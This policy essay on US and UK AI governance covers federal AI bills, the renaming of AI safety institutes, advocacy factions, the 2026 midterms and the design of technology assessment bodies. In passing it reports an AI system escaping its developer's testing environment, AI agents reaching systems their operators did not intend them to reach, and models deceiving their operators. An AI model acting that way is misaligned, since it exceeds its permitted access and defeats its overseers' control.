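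The draft would forbid employers to retaliate against workers who report violations of federal AI law, but its most concrete new duty for employers concerns mass layoffs. If AI was a substantial factor, the legal notice to workers would have to say so and estimate the percentage of job losses it caused. According to *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), a guide by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, an estimate made in good faith would satisfy the law. In *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. The notices would also miss the trainee accountants in the earlier example, because a company can stop hiring without laying anyone off.

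On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part on catastrophic risk as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as a set of audits and transparency reports drawn from the larger draft. The press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), doesn't mention monitoring the workforce. One sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

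*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that a preference for such striking events is itself dangerous. In its scenario, set around 2049, AI systems allocate resources to whatever is most salient. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more of it to the AI systems, and people lose the skill they would need to object. Congress in 2026 is far from that scenario. The sponsors may also have split the draft simply because labour statistics belong to a different committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to its energy and science committees.

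Other members of Congress have continued to work on AI's effects on labour. GovAI counted six bills on AI and work between March 2025 and March 2026. In June, the Office of Sen. Todd Young announced another, from two Republicans and a Democrat (*Young, Kelly, Banks Introduce Bill to Track, Inform AI's Impact*, 2026). FedScoop reported that Ted Budd, the Republican who asked the White House to let the security institute publish, had joined the Democrat Mark Warner in proposing a public source of workforce data. A House committee has advanced a bill on AI adoption statistics (Traders Union, *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection*). At a Senate hearing in July, experts said that AI might do more to change people's tasks than to cause mass unemployment (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026).

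This interest from both parties suggests that AI's social effects can be studied without the work becoming partisan. Most of the proposals concern surveys and published totals. One stricter bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require federal agencies and many companies to report AI's effects on their jobs every quarter, according to Built In. It would come closer to creating an owner with access to data, though GovAI's doubt about attributing layoffs to AI applies to these reports too.

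### The amendment on data centres

Data centres are a more physical example of structural harm. Each company lawfully buys electricity and water for its own buildings, but their combined demand may raise nearby residents' bills or make water scarcer. Luz Rivas's amendment would have let the standards agency NIST study these effects on communities, but she dropped it in June after what she described as a threat to pull the whole bill, Roll Call reported.

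The bill passed the committee by 34 votes to 1 (Davidson, 2026, *House committee advances data center study bill*). Its sponsor, the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, argued in *Rep. Subramanyam’s Legislation to Create Data Center Energy Measurement Standards* (Office of Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, 2026) that without standard measurements communities "can't make fully-informed decisions" about where to put data centres. The title in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9372* (2026) covers measuring energy use and improving forecasts of demand. NIST would therefore help measure data centres' energy use, but another body would have to study how their demand affects towns.

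The Obernolte–Trahan draft asks nearly the opposite question. It would have the GAO report on federal rules that unduly burden AI infrastructure, including energy.

The House did back one such study in September 2025, when it adopted an amendment by the Oregon Democrat Maxine Dexter that would make the Energy Department examine water use at data centres (*Dexter's Amendment to Protect Water from Data Center Strain Passes Republican-Controlled House*, Office of Rep. Maxine Dexter, 2025). Republicans controlled the House in both this case and the Rivas case, so the difference may lie in the committee, the timing or the wording. The Rivas case still shows that a structural question can be dropped before any vote, which, unlike a cut to an existing body, leaves almost no record unless someone complains.

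### The case for scattered ownership

A single body for all structural risks might be worse than the present arrangement. Labour statisticians, competition lawyers and bank supervisors know their fields better than a new AI office would, and they have legal powers that took decades to acquire. Companies might also give a statistical agency wage data that they would refuse to give a body with close ties to intelligence services.

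Spreading the research across agencies also protects it politically. Congress ended the OTA by leaving its funding out of one spending bill, but anyone trying to end all research on AI's effects would have to defeat several agencies with different supporters. Small labour bills may also pass where a large package stalls. Fisher Phillips reports that labour advocates and a House Democratic commission on AI opposed the Obernolte–Trahan draft, the commission within hours of its release. The draft's override of state laws on AI development, one of its most disputed parts, is unrelated to counting jobs.

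Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Treasury, Bank of England and Financial Services Authority shared responsibility for financial stability, but none had both the duty and the powers to deal with dangers that built up across the whole system. After the crisis, Britain created a Financial Policy Committee and the United States a Financial Stability Oversight Council to watch for such dangers, while specialist supervisors continued their work. But a single owner does not guarantee that such dangers are dealt with. Ireland's banks also collapsed, although its central bank and financial regulator were already in one organisation.

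Dividing responsibility among several bodies is probably good enough for AI's effects on jobs, if statisticians get better data, and it is adequate for the ordinary market power of AI companies. It is least adequate for the loss of human influence and for failures among interacting AI agents, because these harms arise from connections between fields that different bodies monitor.

### What would show that a gap had done harm

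To prove that harm occurred because no public body was responsible for a risk, an investigator would need to establish when the warning data first existed, when a public body learned of them, and what decision it would have made differently in between had it known.

Suppose AI companies' records showed in 2026 that firms were giving trainee accounting work to AI, but official statistics did not show the fall in hiring until 2029. If the government paid to train another 50,000 accountants in the meantime, the delay would have a measurable cost. There would be no such cost if official statistics had shown the change within a few months, or if the government would have trained the accountants anyway.

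For interacting agents, the clearest evidence of a gap in oversight would be an inquiry finding that two regulators each had half the information needed to foresee a failure. For public knowledge, it would be a long-term study showing that people's ability to manage without AI had fallen sharply while official surveys recorded only rising use and satisfaction. The absence of such cases would be only weak reassurance, because few people are looking for them.

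Concentration of power may be the easiest of these risks to check now. When the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, some federal offices may have found out how much they relied on its models. The GAO could ask how long those offices needed to replace the models, how much it cost, and whether anyone had measured the dependence beforehand.

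## Whether AI safety advocates gained or lost from the security framing

People often use "AI safety advocates" for all campaigners who want governments to monitor AI, but these campaigners disagree about how much it matters if a structural risk goes unmonitored. Some think a country that stops training accountants is in serious danger. Others would give up every study of jobs for one reliable test of whether a model can escape its makers' control. The same change of remit can therefore be a gain for some campaigners and a loss for others.

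### Catastrophe, rights and structural change

Some advocates, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, worry most about catastrophes, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Rights groups, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, care more about discrimination, privacy and accountability. A looser collection of unions, economists and critics of corporate power worries about structural change, including who loses work and who ends up owning the systems that everyone depends on.

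Safety advocates had argued over the name "AI safety" before any minister dropped it. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recounts how people worried about extinction gave up the name once outsiders had adopted it, switched to "AI alignment" and lost that name too. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* defines AI safety as long-term concern about hostile superintelligence, as distinct from "AI ethics", which covers bias and intellectual property.

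*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to American AI politics, lists safety and ethics as separate factions. It also lists the AI populists, who draw support from tech workers and teachers' unions and think the problem is "who controls AI, not the technology".

### The case that the framing helped

On the day of the British renaming, Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, argued that safety advocates had gained from the security framing. *The AI Security era has begun* called the change "a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks", though some people thought Britain was turning away from the gravest dangers. It argued that combining ethics with safety had made progress on safety harder, because Republicans who disliked one part of a package would block all of it. Advocates who wanted action against catastrophe should therefore ask for that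 alone. The newsletter considered bias important but "politically intractable in the near future", though it made an exception for AI's effect on work. It also thought that the British government's main motive was to please President Trump.

This is the argument that each new subject adds opponents, applied to a coalition of campaigners instead of a public body.

ARI's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the American renaming four months later. In the statement that MacKenzie published, he called it the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, but added that lawmakers still had to give the institute enough resources and authority. The statement also noted that NIST, the institute's parent agency, had begun evaluating advanced AI during Trump's first term, which gave Republicans a reason to see the work as their own.

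Later events partly support Carson's reading. The American institute kept testing leading models and won a unanimous committee vote, but it did not get the resources he asked for.

Advocates who fear loss of control can also point to a change in how officials treat that risk. In 2025 Brookings dismissed the idea as fantasy, and Lutnick left it off the American institute's list of tasks. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, said the institute still took the control of very advanced systems seriously. By October 2026 British ministers were considering changes to a cyber-security bill to cover AI systems that escape human oversight. In Washington, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control at its first meeting.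 The same month, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House energy committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

Some conservatives now separate AI safety from bias, much as Transformer had recommended. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, renamed its AI programme "Super Intelligence Policy" in November 2026. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond called superintelligence "an urgent question of national readiness" and described treating it as an extension of old debates over social media algorithms as a "category mistake". A conservative who accepts this distinction can worry about runaway AI without reopening the dispute over censorship.

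But the framing may not have caused the change. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*, a newsletter from May 2026, traced Washington's sudden interest to the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, two models with strong hacking abilities. That summer, AI agents also got into computer systems their operators had not meant them to reach. Officials would have read the same news even if the institute had kept the word "safety". The framing probably had more effect on who took charge of the response, since the director of national intelligence leads the Force and the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models need classified testing.

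### The case that it hurt

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that the American change moved the institute away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and competition. They pointed out that OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 to turn the institute into a single "front door" to the government. In June, Lutnick described the institute's role as "primary point of contact". If OpenAI's request influenced him, the industry gained more from the new remit than the safety movement did.

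They also analysed the 10,068 public comments on the administration's AI Action Plan. Almost 94 per cent of the civil society respondents stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41 per cent of the submissions from large technology companies supported faster development. These figures suggest that rights groups and safety groups were still asking for similar things in early 2025. They don't measure public opinion, because people who write to a government consultation already care about its subject.

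The halt to the American institute's reports on models was a clear loss for advocates who wanted outsiders to see the results. The institute also became less independent. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the institute. That would have been around April 2026, when the White House removed Collin Burns as director after four days.

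Whether the framing broke an alliance with rights groups is harder to establish. In February 2025, when the institute seemed about to lose most of its staff, the Center for Democracy and Technology defended it alongside ARI and the Center for AI Policy (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the rights group, called the institute's job "a basic, commonsense role" coordinating work for the whole industry. She was defending a body that had done little on bias. Rights groups had less reason to defend the institute again after June, when its tasks no longer included discrimination and privacy. But the older quarrel over names suggests that the alliance was already weak.

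Campaign spending has since widened the gap between the safety and ethics factions. By Gage's count, safety and populist campaign groups spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections, while the ethics faction spent nothing.

Carson's defence of the institute in February 2025 also shows how a security argument can work against the person who makes it. He called the planned cuts "a gift to China". That is a good argument for paying testers, but politicians used the same premise, that America must stay ahead, to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. An advocate who has relied on the race with China may find it awkward to ask for a pause later.

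Some advocates dispute the premise. Astral Codex Ten argues that safety rules affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, calls the China argument "debunked" because California has had a law on advanced AI since January and many of the leading companies are still there. Her evidence is thin, because companies seldom move within a year and the law is fairly light. The race argument also failed in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state laws. So the argument has not prevented restraint, although it has made advocates work hard to defend laws that states had already passed.

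People worried about structural change lost little in the United States, where the institute had hardly worked on their concerns. In Britain they gained a team, but the institute dropped some of the questions they cared about. Politico, as quoted by Transformer, reported that the British institute's website had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and removed references to "unequal outcomes".

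By 2026, Transformer, the newsletter that had recommended a narrower agenda, was publishing concerns that the movement itself was too narrow. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack inspired by fears of AI catastrophe, suggested that a technical community had sounded the alarm "before building a broadly-appealing coalition". The newsletter's writers may disagree with one another, and a broad movement can still ask for a narrow institute. But a movement that wants unions and parents on its side will find it difficult to tell them that jobs and children's chatbots are someone else's responsibility.

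### The choice in 2025

Even a secretive testing office is a gain for safety advocates if the American institute would have closed without the change, but critics are right to count what it gave up as a loss if it would have survived with a broad remit.

The institute was in real danger of closing. According to Meyer, Axios and Bloomberg reported on 19 February 2025 that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The plan targeted staff on probation, which usually lasts a year, and the institute was so new that this included most of its staff. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier, and NIST had no permanent head. The institute had also played no part in that month's AI summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, called for less regulation.

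The institute "narrowly" escaped the worst of the cuts, according to Axios. This was more than three months before it changed its name, so the new name can't be the reason. A security argument might be, since Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy warned that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks, but nobody has shown that officials listened to him. The plan was to cut staff by length of service, so an institute with a different remit would have been in the same danger.

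Other evidence suggests that the institute had supporters in the new administration. At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick praised NIST's work on AI and said he wanted the world to follow American standards. Transformer noted that Scale AI, which had once employed Kratsios, had just agreed to test models for the institute, and took this as a sign that the institute would last. The draft announcement of late May, which left the institute's duties largely unchanged, also suggests support.

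So there was a third option between a broad institute and no institute. The Center for AI Policy had described it on the day of the British change, when it accepted that Americans might copy the new label but wanted them to keep working on both misuse and technical faults, such as a model that deceives its operators. The Federation of American Scientists asked for something similar in its memo that year. Lutnick could probably have approved this without much political damage. An institute that measured discrimination was much less likely, because the same administration was cancelling grants on such subjects.

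The choice can be put as a rough rule. A group does better with a narrow institute when:

chance that a broad institute survives < chance that a narrow one survives × (value of the narrow institute's work ÷ value of the broad institute's work)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow institute has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. A group worried about pandemics might value its work nine-tenths as much as a broad institute's, and should then accept the narrowing unless the broad institute's chance of surviving is above 81 per cent. A rights group might value the narrow work only a twentieth as much as the broad work, and should then reject the narrowing if the broad institute has even a 5 per cent chance. Reasonable advocates who agreed about the politics of 2025 could therefore still disagree about whether to accept a narrower institute.

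The rule treats survival as all or nothing, which makes the American institute look more successful than it is. A testing office that can't publish is less useful to outside campaigners than the one Carson welcomed.

Closure was never a serious prospect in Britain, since Labour had already kept the institute after taking office. The realistic alternative to the security framing was an institute that also studied bias, perhaps with cooler relations with Washington. Rights groups therefore lost that work without gaining the institute's survival in return.

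### A ledger of gains and losses

| Group | Goal | Position in December 2026 | Gain or loss from the framing | Does the entry depend on the alternative in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Government tests of leading models | Both institutes run them | US: gain. UK: little change | US: yes, because it is a gain only if the institute would otherwise have closed or shrunk |
| Catastrophe | Official concern about loss of control | In British plans and on the White House's agenda | Small gain, since events did most of the work | Hardly |
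| Catastrophe | Public and independent results | UK: still published. US: reports on models stopped in June 2026 | US: loss. UK: none so far | US: partly, because officials might have stopped a broader institute's security reports too |
| Catastrophe | Legal limits on developers | Some US states have acted; Congress has passed no such law, and the UK institute has no powers over companies | Unclear | Hardly |
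| Rights | Public tests of models for bias | Neither institute does this | UK: loss. US: loss of a promise more than of work | US: yes, because an institute that tested for bias might not have lasted |
| Structural change | Studies of work and dependence on AI | A small British team and no American one | UK: modest gain. US: little change | UK: partly, because a "safety" institute might have set up the same team |

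Groups that fear an AI catastrophe gained on balance from the security framing, though less than they might have hoped in June 2025. The strength of their position depends on the American entry for testing, which depends on how close the institute came to losing its staff. Nothing published shows that officials required the institute to accept a narrower remit in exchange for sparing it.

The American case is the hardest to count as a gain or a loss on published results. The NSA and the White House were interested in the institute because it tested for dangerous hacking abilities. An institute with a broad mandate would have done that testing too, and officials could have stopped those reports while leaving its studies of schools and hospitals alone. Its advocates would then have kept a public voice on some subjects, unless the administration had closed the institute over one of them.

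### The November 2026 elections

The security framing appealed to American advocates mainly because it brought Republican consent, which matters less since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Anthropic had given $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, a network that Carson now speaks for and that backed pro-safety candidates in both parties. Gage found that the network's Democratic candidates won, while most of its Republicans lost.

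Republican votes still matter. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim expected a tough law with mandatory testing in early 2027, and thought the defeat might make Trump more willing to sign one. National security is still the argument most likely to win over those Republicans, and the president will control the institute until January 2029 even if Congress disagrees with him.

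The new majority may also bring back subjects that the framing set aside. Trahan writes that strong safety and transparency rules once seemed the best she could hope for under Republicans but are now only a starting point. Her revised FRONTIER Act would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and let the government pause a model. But she says voters want Congress to do "more than merely prevent an AI-induced disaster", citing jobs and responsibility for harm by AI agents. The day before the election, Will (2026) reported a new bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*.

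The clearest victory for structural questions came from voters, who went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, Gage reports. The same subject, which Luz Rivas's abandoned amendment addressed, had looked too divisive for a small technical bill in June, but Republicans may now be slower to block it.

The elections were a weaker endorsement of AI regulation in general. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But when a New York Times and Siena poll let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5 per cent gave AI or data centres as the most important (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also found it unclear how much AI affected the races for Congress.

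Rights groups see an opportunity but do not yet have a plan. In a discussion published as *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026), Givens said that voters felt "deeply disempowered" by both the economy and the government. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen recalled that the push for regulation after ChatGPT appeared had lasted about six months. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes a party divided between progressives who want worker protections and limits on data centres, others who would start with disclosure rules and child safety, and a group that has taken up the safety lobby's demands for independent audits. It quotes a party insider who said the camps were "warring in the dark". If those camps bargain over one large bill, that will be a second test of Transformer's 2025 warning about packages,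 this time with Democrats writing the bill.

Some of the advocates who fear catastrophe think the test will come too late. The evaluator METR reported in November that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's research, and part of the safety movement gave up hope that legislation could arrive in time. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, call that premature and look to the states, above all California, where a report commissioned by the governor proposed emergency shutdown orders. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, others are debating whether to press companies to stop advancing or to help the most responsible developer stay ahead. The second option is a race argument made within the safety movement. For anyone who expects the danger within months, government testers who already have access to the models are more useful than a better institute in 2028,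 even if they report only to the White House.

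## Ways to give a broad remit to a body that can survive

The bodies described so far closed or shrank for different reasons. Congress left the OTA out of a spending bill, a president dismissed the health agency's staff, and the law authorizing the Global Engagement Center expired. Supporters of broad technology assessment think a legislature can guard against each of these threats when it designs a body.

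Between 1986 and 2000, several European parliaments and governments adopted the American idea of technology assessment. They gave their bodies broad remits but organised them in different ways, so these cases offer a test of which arrangements survive.

| Body | Remit | Legal basis | Who chooses the studies | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathenau Instituut, Netherlands, 1986 | Ethical, social, cultural and legal sides of science and technology | Ministerial decree | Its own board, plus requests from parliament | Open, with about 60 staff |
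| Danish Board of Technology, 1986 | Effects of technology on society and individuals; public debate | Act of 1995 | Its own board, with no members of parliament | Abolished in 2012; now a private foundation |
| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), UK, 1989 | Any scientific or technical issue before Parliament | Decisions of both Houses | A board of MPs, peers and scientists | Open; permanent since 2001 |
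| Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (TAB), Germany, 1990 | Effects of science and technology | Parliament's rules of procedure and a contract | A committee, after all party groups confer | Open; contract runs to August 2028 |
| Institute Society and Technology, Flanders, 2000 | Effects and public acceptance of new technology | Decree of the Flemish Parliament, which has the force of law | A board, half of it members of parliament | Closed at the end of 2012 |

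Many of these details come from the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, published by EPTA, the network that links such bodies. Its entries read largely as self-descriptions, so they are more reliable on rules and dates than on how much politicians valued the work.

### Two closures without a party fight

Denmark's technology assessment body was highly independent. Its board chose what to study and could not include members of parliament. Unions, employers, local governments, research councils and similar groups nominated seven of the board's eleven members. The body defined technology broadly enough to include housing and working conditions, and it used consensus conferences, in which a panel of citizens questions experts and writes up its conclusions.

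On 15 November 2011 all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed to add 300 million kroner to a research fund, and to cover about 3 per cent of the increase by ending the board's grant of 10.5 million. The research ministry's draft repeal law, Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2011), contains no complaint about the board's work or the range of its subjects. Three days after the deal, the board's sister organisations protested in an open letter to the parliament's president, which EPTA (2011) printed for all members, but the closure went ahead.

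In its entry for EPTA, the board blamed ten years of rivalry between left and right in Danish politics, which it said had reduced cooperation between the parties and, with it, their demand for independent assessments. Requests for parliamentary hearings had dropped sharply in the previous five years. A critic might say that members of parliament had lost interest in the board. Either way, it had few users left to defend it.

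The staff carried on as a private foundation funded by paid projects, and expected a turnover of about 9 million kroner. The foundation has called itself Democracy X since 2024, according to EPTA's *Denmark*. It kept its methods and much of its income, but the Danish parliament no longer has a public body with a duty to advise it on technology.

The Flemish institute had almost the opposite design. Eight of its sixteen board members were MPs from various parties, and one of them chaired the board. It employed only four to six researchers, who laid out options for politicians and avoided recommending any. In October 2011 the parliament's leadership decided to close it, on the advice of a cross-party working group. The Green member had left the group that May, complaining that the others had concluded too quickly that institutes should close. According to EPTA, the parliament's stated reason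 was that it should not pay for research that others could do better. The Flemish government later moved the research, and a large part of the budget, to VITO, a technological research organisation.

Neither closure followed a public attack on a divisive study. Both bodies cost little, and the politicians who closed them could say that the money or the work was going somewhere better.

### What each design choice guards against

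A law protects a body from a minister or president who acts alone, and Lewis's American figures suggest that this protection is valuable. In these five cases, though, the two bodies with laws of their own closed and the three without survived. Five cases can't show that laws do harm, but laws may plausibly help less in Europe, where a cabinet usually has, or can find, the parliamentary majority to repeal them. In the United States the president and Congress are more often at odds.

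The Dutch institute makes up for its weaker legal basis with procedural safeguards. Under the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Instellingbesluit Rathenau Instituut* (2009), the institute's board nominates new members for the minister to appoint. The minister must send the institute's work programme to parliament with a ministerial view on it, and an outside committee evaluates the institute every five years. A minister who disliked the institute's subjects could still revoke the decree, but would find it hard to interfere quietly.

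Legislatures balance a board by party so that it won't seem partisan. Germany goes further than the OTA did by giving each party group in the Bundestag one seat, whatever the group's size, on the panel that prepares decisions about TAB. The governing parties chose this model in 1989 over rival plans from the Social Democrats and the Greens, according to TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag*. By 1993 the Social Democrats were co-sponsoring the motion to make the office permanent, and in June 2023 the committee unanimously renewed the contract of TAB's operator, TAB reported. The drawback of consensus is that a party can probably block a subject it strongly dislikes. The Flemish case also shows that politicians who sit on a board will not necessarily defend it.

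More people need a body that works on request than one that chooses its own studies, because requests create users. In one round, according to EPTA, German legislators proposed nearly 70 subjects and TAB had room for 12. But a body that only answers requests can't warn parliament about something no member has noticed, a problem the OTA had from the start. Denmark's board could give such warnings because parliament could only suggest subjects to it, but fewer members then had a study they had asked for.

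The Rathenau Instituut now runs its own programmes for six years at a time and also takes requests from the Dutch House of Representatives. In September 2025 the House asked it to examine whether recommendation algorithms might influence elections, a subject close to the one that ended several American offices. After the October election the institute told members that outsiders could hardly detect coordinated interference without the platforms' internal data, and that members could ask the companies to publish their own reviews. It did not report any citizen's posts. The institute also works for security clients, though it has no security remit. Rathenau Instituut's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) says that when the domestic intelligence service asked how digital technology would change human contact over ten years, the institute's advice included legal limits on the intelligence services' use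 of new data.

Presenting options without recommendations should also reduce partisan anger, though the evidence that it does is poor. The Flemish institute followed this rule and closed, while the Dutch one recommends policies, such as European protection for data about people's brains, and still exists. An American body may need the rule more, because the parties there are further apart. The rule also means that few people owe the body a political victory, as Gibbons noticed at the OTA.

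A body funded from several sources, or within a larger budget, is a harder target for cuts than the OTA and the Danish board were. The Dutch institute's money is part of the state grant to the national science academy, which must pass on the amount the ministry has set. Parliament's general services provide POST's offices and computers, and research councils, charities and universities pay for many of the young scientists who write its reports. Closing POST would therefore save very little that a politician could announce. However, a host can underfund a body without a vote, so the Dutch decree lets a mediator settle disputes between the institute and the academy.

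POST also began on outside money. Michael Clark, a Conservative MP, told the Commons (Hansard, 2000) that he and his colleagues had asked Margaret Thatcher for government funding. She refused, told them to raise it elsewhere and wrote the first cheque, for £100. They collected more than £170,000 in two years. Parliament took over the funding in 1992 and made the office permanent in 2000, after members had had a decade to become familiar with it.

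POST's survival is better explained by busy members being able to use its work than by its size. Clark thought it had lasted because it stayed small while the OTA grew too large and expensive, but this is doubtful, because Congress had allowed the OTA only four more permanent staff since 1984, and the Flemish institute was about as small as POST. Most of POST's reports are four pages long, and one MP praised them for passing "the cornflakes test", meaning that he could understand one over breakfast. By 2012 about 220 MPs and 170 peers had asked to receive every report. But in the 2000 debate Peter Lilley, a former cabinet minister, admitted that he hardly knew the office existed, and asked why it had never studied global warming, although it had published on the subject since 1990.

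All five bodies published their work. Confidential answers may help a body avoid some quarrels, as they did for the CRS, but journalists and outside groups cannot defend reports they have never seen. As a compromise, a committee in Germany approves TAB's final reports before TAB publishes them. This lets every party raise objections before publication, but it also allows the committee to delay a report if it wants to.

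The remaining choice is between one broad body and several narrow ones that contribute to a shared report. Several bodies are harder to close in one vote, but someone still has to combine their findings, and that person needs money and protection too. None of the European cases tests the arrangement with several bodies.

Of these choices, regular use by legislators best distinguishes the bodies that survived from those that closed, followed by funding from within a larger budget. This is close to the view that expert bodies close when they lose support. Design can encourage legislators to use a body but can't ensure that they do.

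### The GAO's technology team

The American substitute for the OTA is a team inside the GAO. Congress told the GAO to build up this work from 2002, and the office had produced 16 technology assessments by 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2019 it created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. In September 2025 the GAO told Gabriel Duffany, writing for the newspaper Capitol Hill Citizen, that it had published nearly 40 assessments since 2019. The team also writes two-page explainers, including one on AI agents, and an annual look at coming trends.

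*Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) quotes the GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, as saying that the team can meet "almost any congressional S&T need". Advocates of a new OTA disagree. The Center for Study of Responsive Law, a group founded by Ralph Nader that campaigns for the OTA's return, points to a 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration. Several people consulted for the review feared that assessments would lose out to ordinary audits because the same staff did both.

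Like the Dutch institute, the team has a large host, but its host, the GAO, has made enemies for a different reason. When House Republicans tried to halve the GAO's budget after its rulings on withheld money, a dispute that did not involve technology assessment, Gene Dodaro warned that he would have to cut back on science and technology work and move staff to studies required by law.

Daniel Schuman, who wrote a design for a new OTA with Zachary Graves, wants Congress to fund technology assessment through a separate budget line. That would keep auditors from absorbing the money, but it would also recreate the kind of line Congress eliminated in 1995. The separate line makes more sense if the GAO loses its independence, because a separate office might then be the only one both parties trusted.

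### Attempts to restart the OTA

Because the 1972 Act is still in force, reviving the OTA requires only money. On 2 May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked the appropriations subcommittee for $6 million. They included Luz Rivas and Suhas Subramanyam, who later worked on the data centre bill. The money would have funded a small start, as Graves and Schuman estimate that the office's 1995 budget was worth $37 million in 2019 prices. No Republican signed the request, and the OTA still had no funding when Duffany's article appeared late that year.

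Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has instead proposed a bill to rename the office the Congressional Office of Technology and revise its duties. His 2019 version had 51 co-sponsors, including one Republican. The next had 31 and the one after that 11, all Democrats. His office said in 2025 that he would reintroduce it before the Congress ended. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, had backed the same changes, but his staff said he would not sponsor them this time, and he is now retiring.

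Graves and Schuman's design addresses the OTA's main weakness more directly than extra money would. They propose easier access for ordinary members, faster reports, a stronger director and more economic analysis. A first-term member who could ask for a short answer in the first month would have some reason to defend the office later.

Just before the midterms, Will described the latest bill to revive the office as a bipartisan push, a sign of wider support. The election results improve the bill's chances, because Democrats will chair the committees that write Congress's own budget from January 2027, but its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. A revival in 2027 would need the consent of a Republican president and some Republican senators. That makes it harder but might help the office last, because Lewis found that agencies created by one party in full control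 faced the greatest danger. If Democrats wait until they hold the White House, they may get a larger office that doesn't last as long.

### An independent clearinghouse for AI audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private AI auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that chose to take part, and assign an auditor to each one. Companies can now pick their own auditors, so an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Assigning auditors would weaken that incentive, and the fees would make the system less dependent on an annual funding vote.

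In their proposal, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh also argue that recent US Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so the government should oversee outside testers instead of doing all the testing itself. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and a president who controlled it could influence which auditors it accredited. Because its fees would be voluntary, a company that disliked an audit could stop paying. If two or three of the largest developers left together, the clearinghouse might lose most of its income.

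The clearinghouse would judge AI systems, so it would do little about structural risks that no one is responsible for. Its most useful idea for a body with a broad remit is to separate the people who pay for a study from the person who chooses who does it.

### A worked example: an annual report on AI, work and opinion

Suppose the new Congress wanted a yearly report on how AI affects jobs and public opinion, and wanted it to outlast a change of government in January 2029. It could pass a law with no expiry date to create an office of about ten people in the legislative branch. The leaders of both chambers would choose the director, as they do for the CBO, from names both parties had agreed on.

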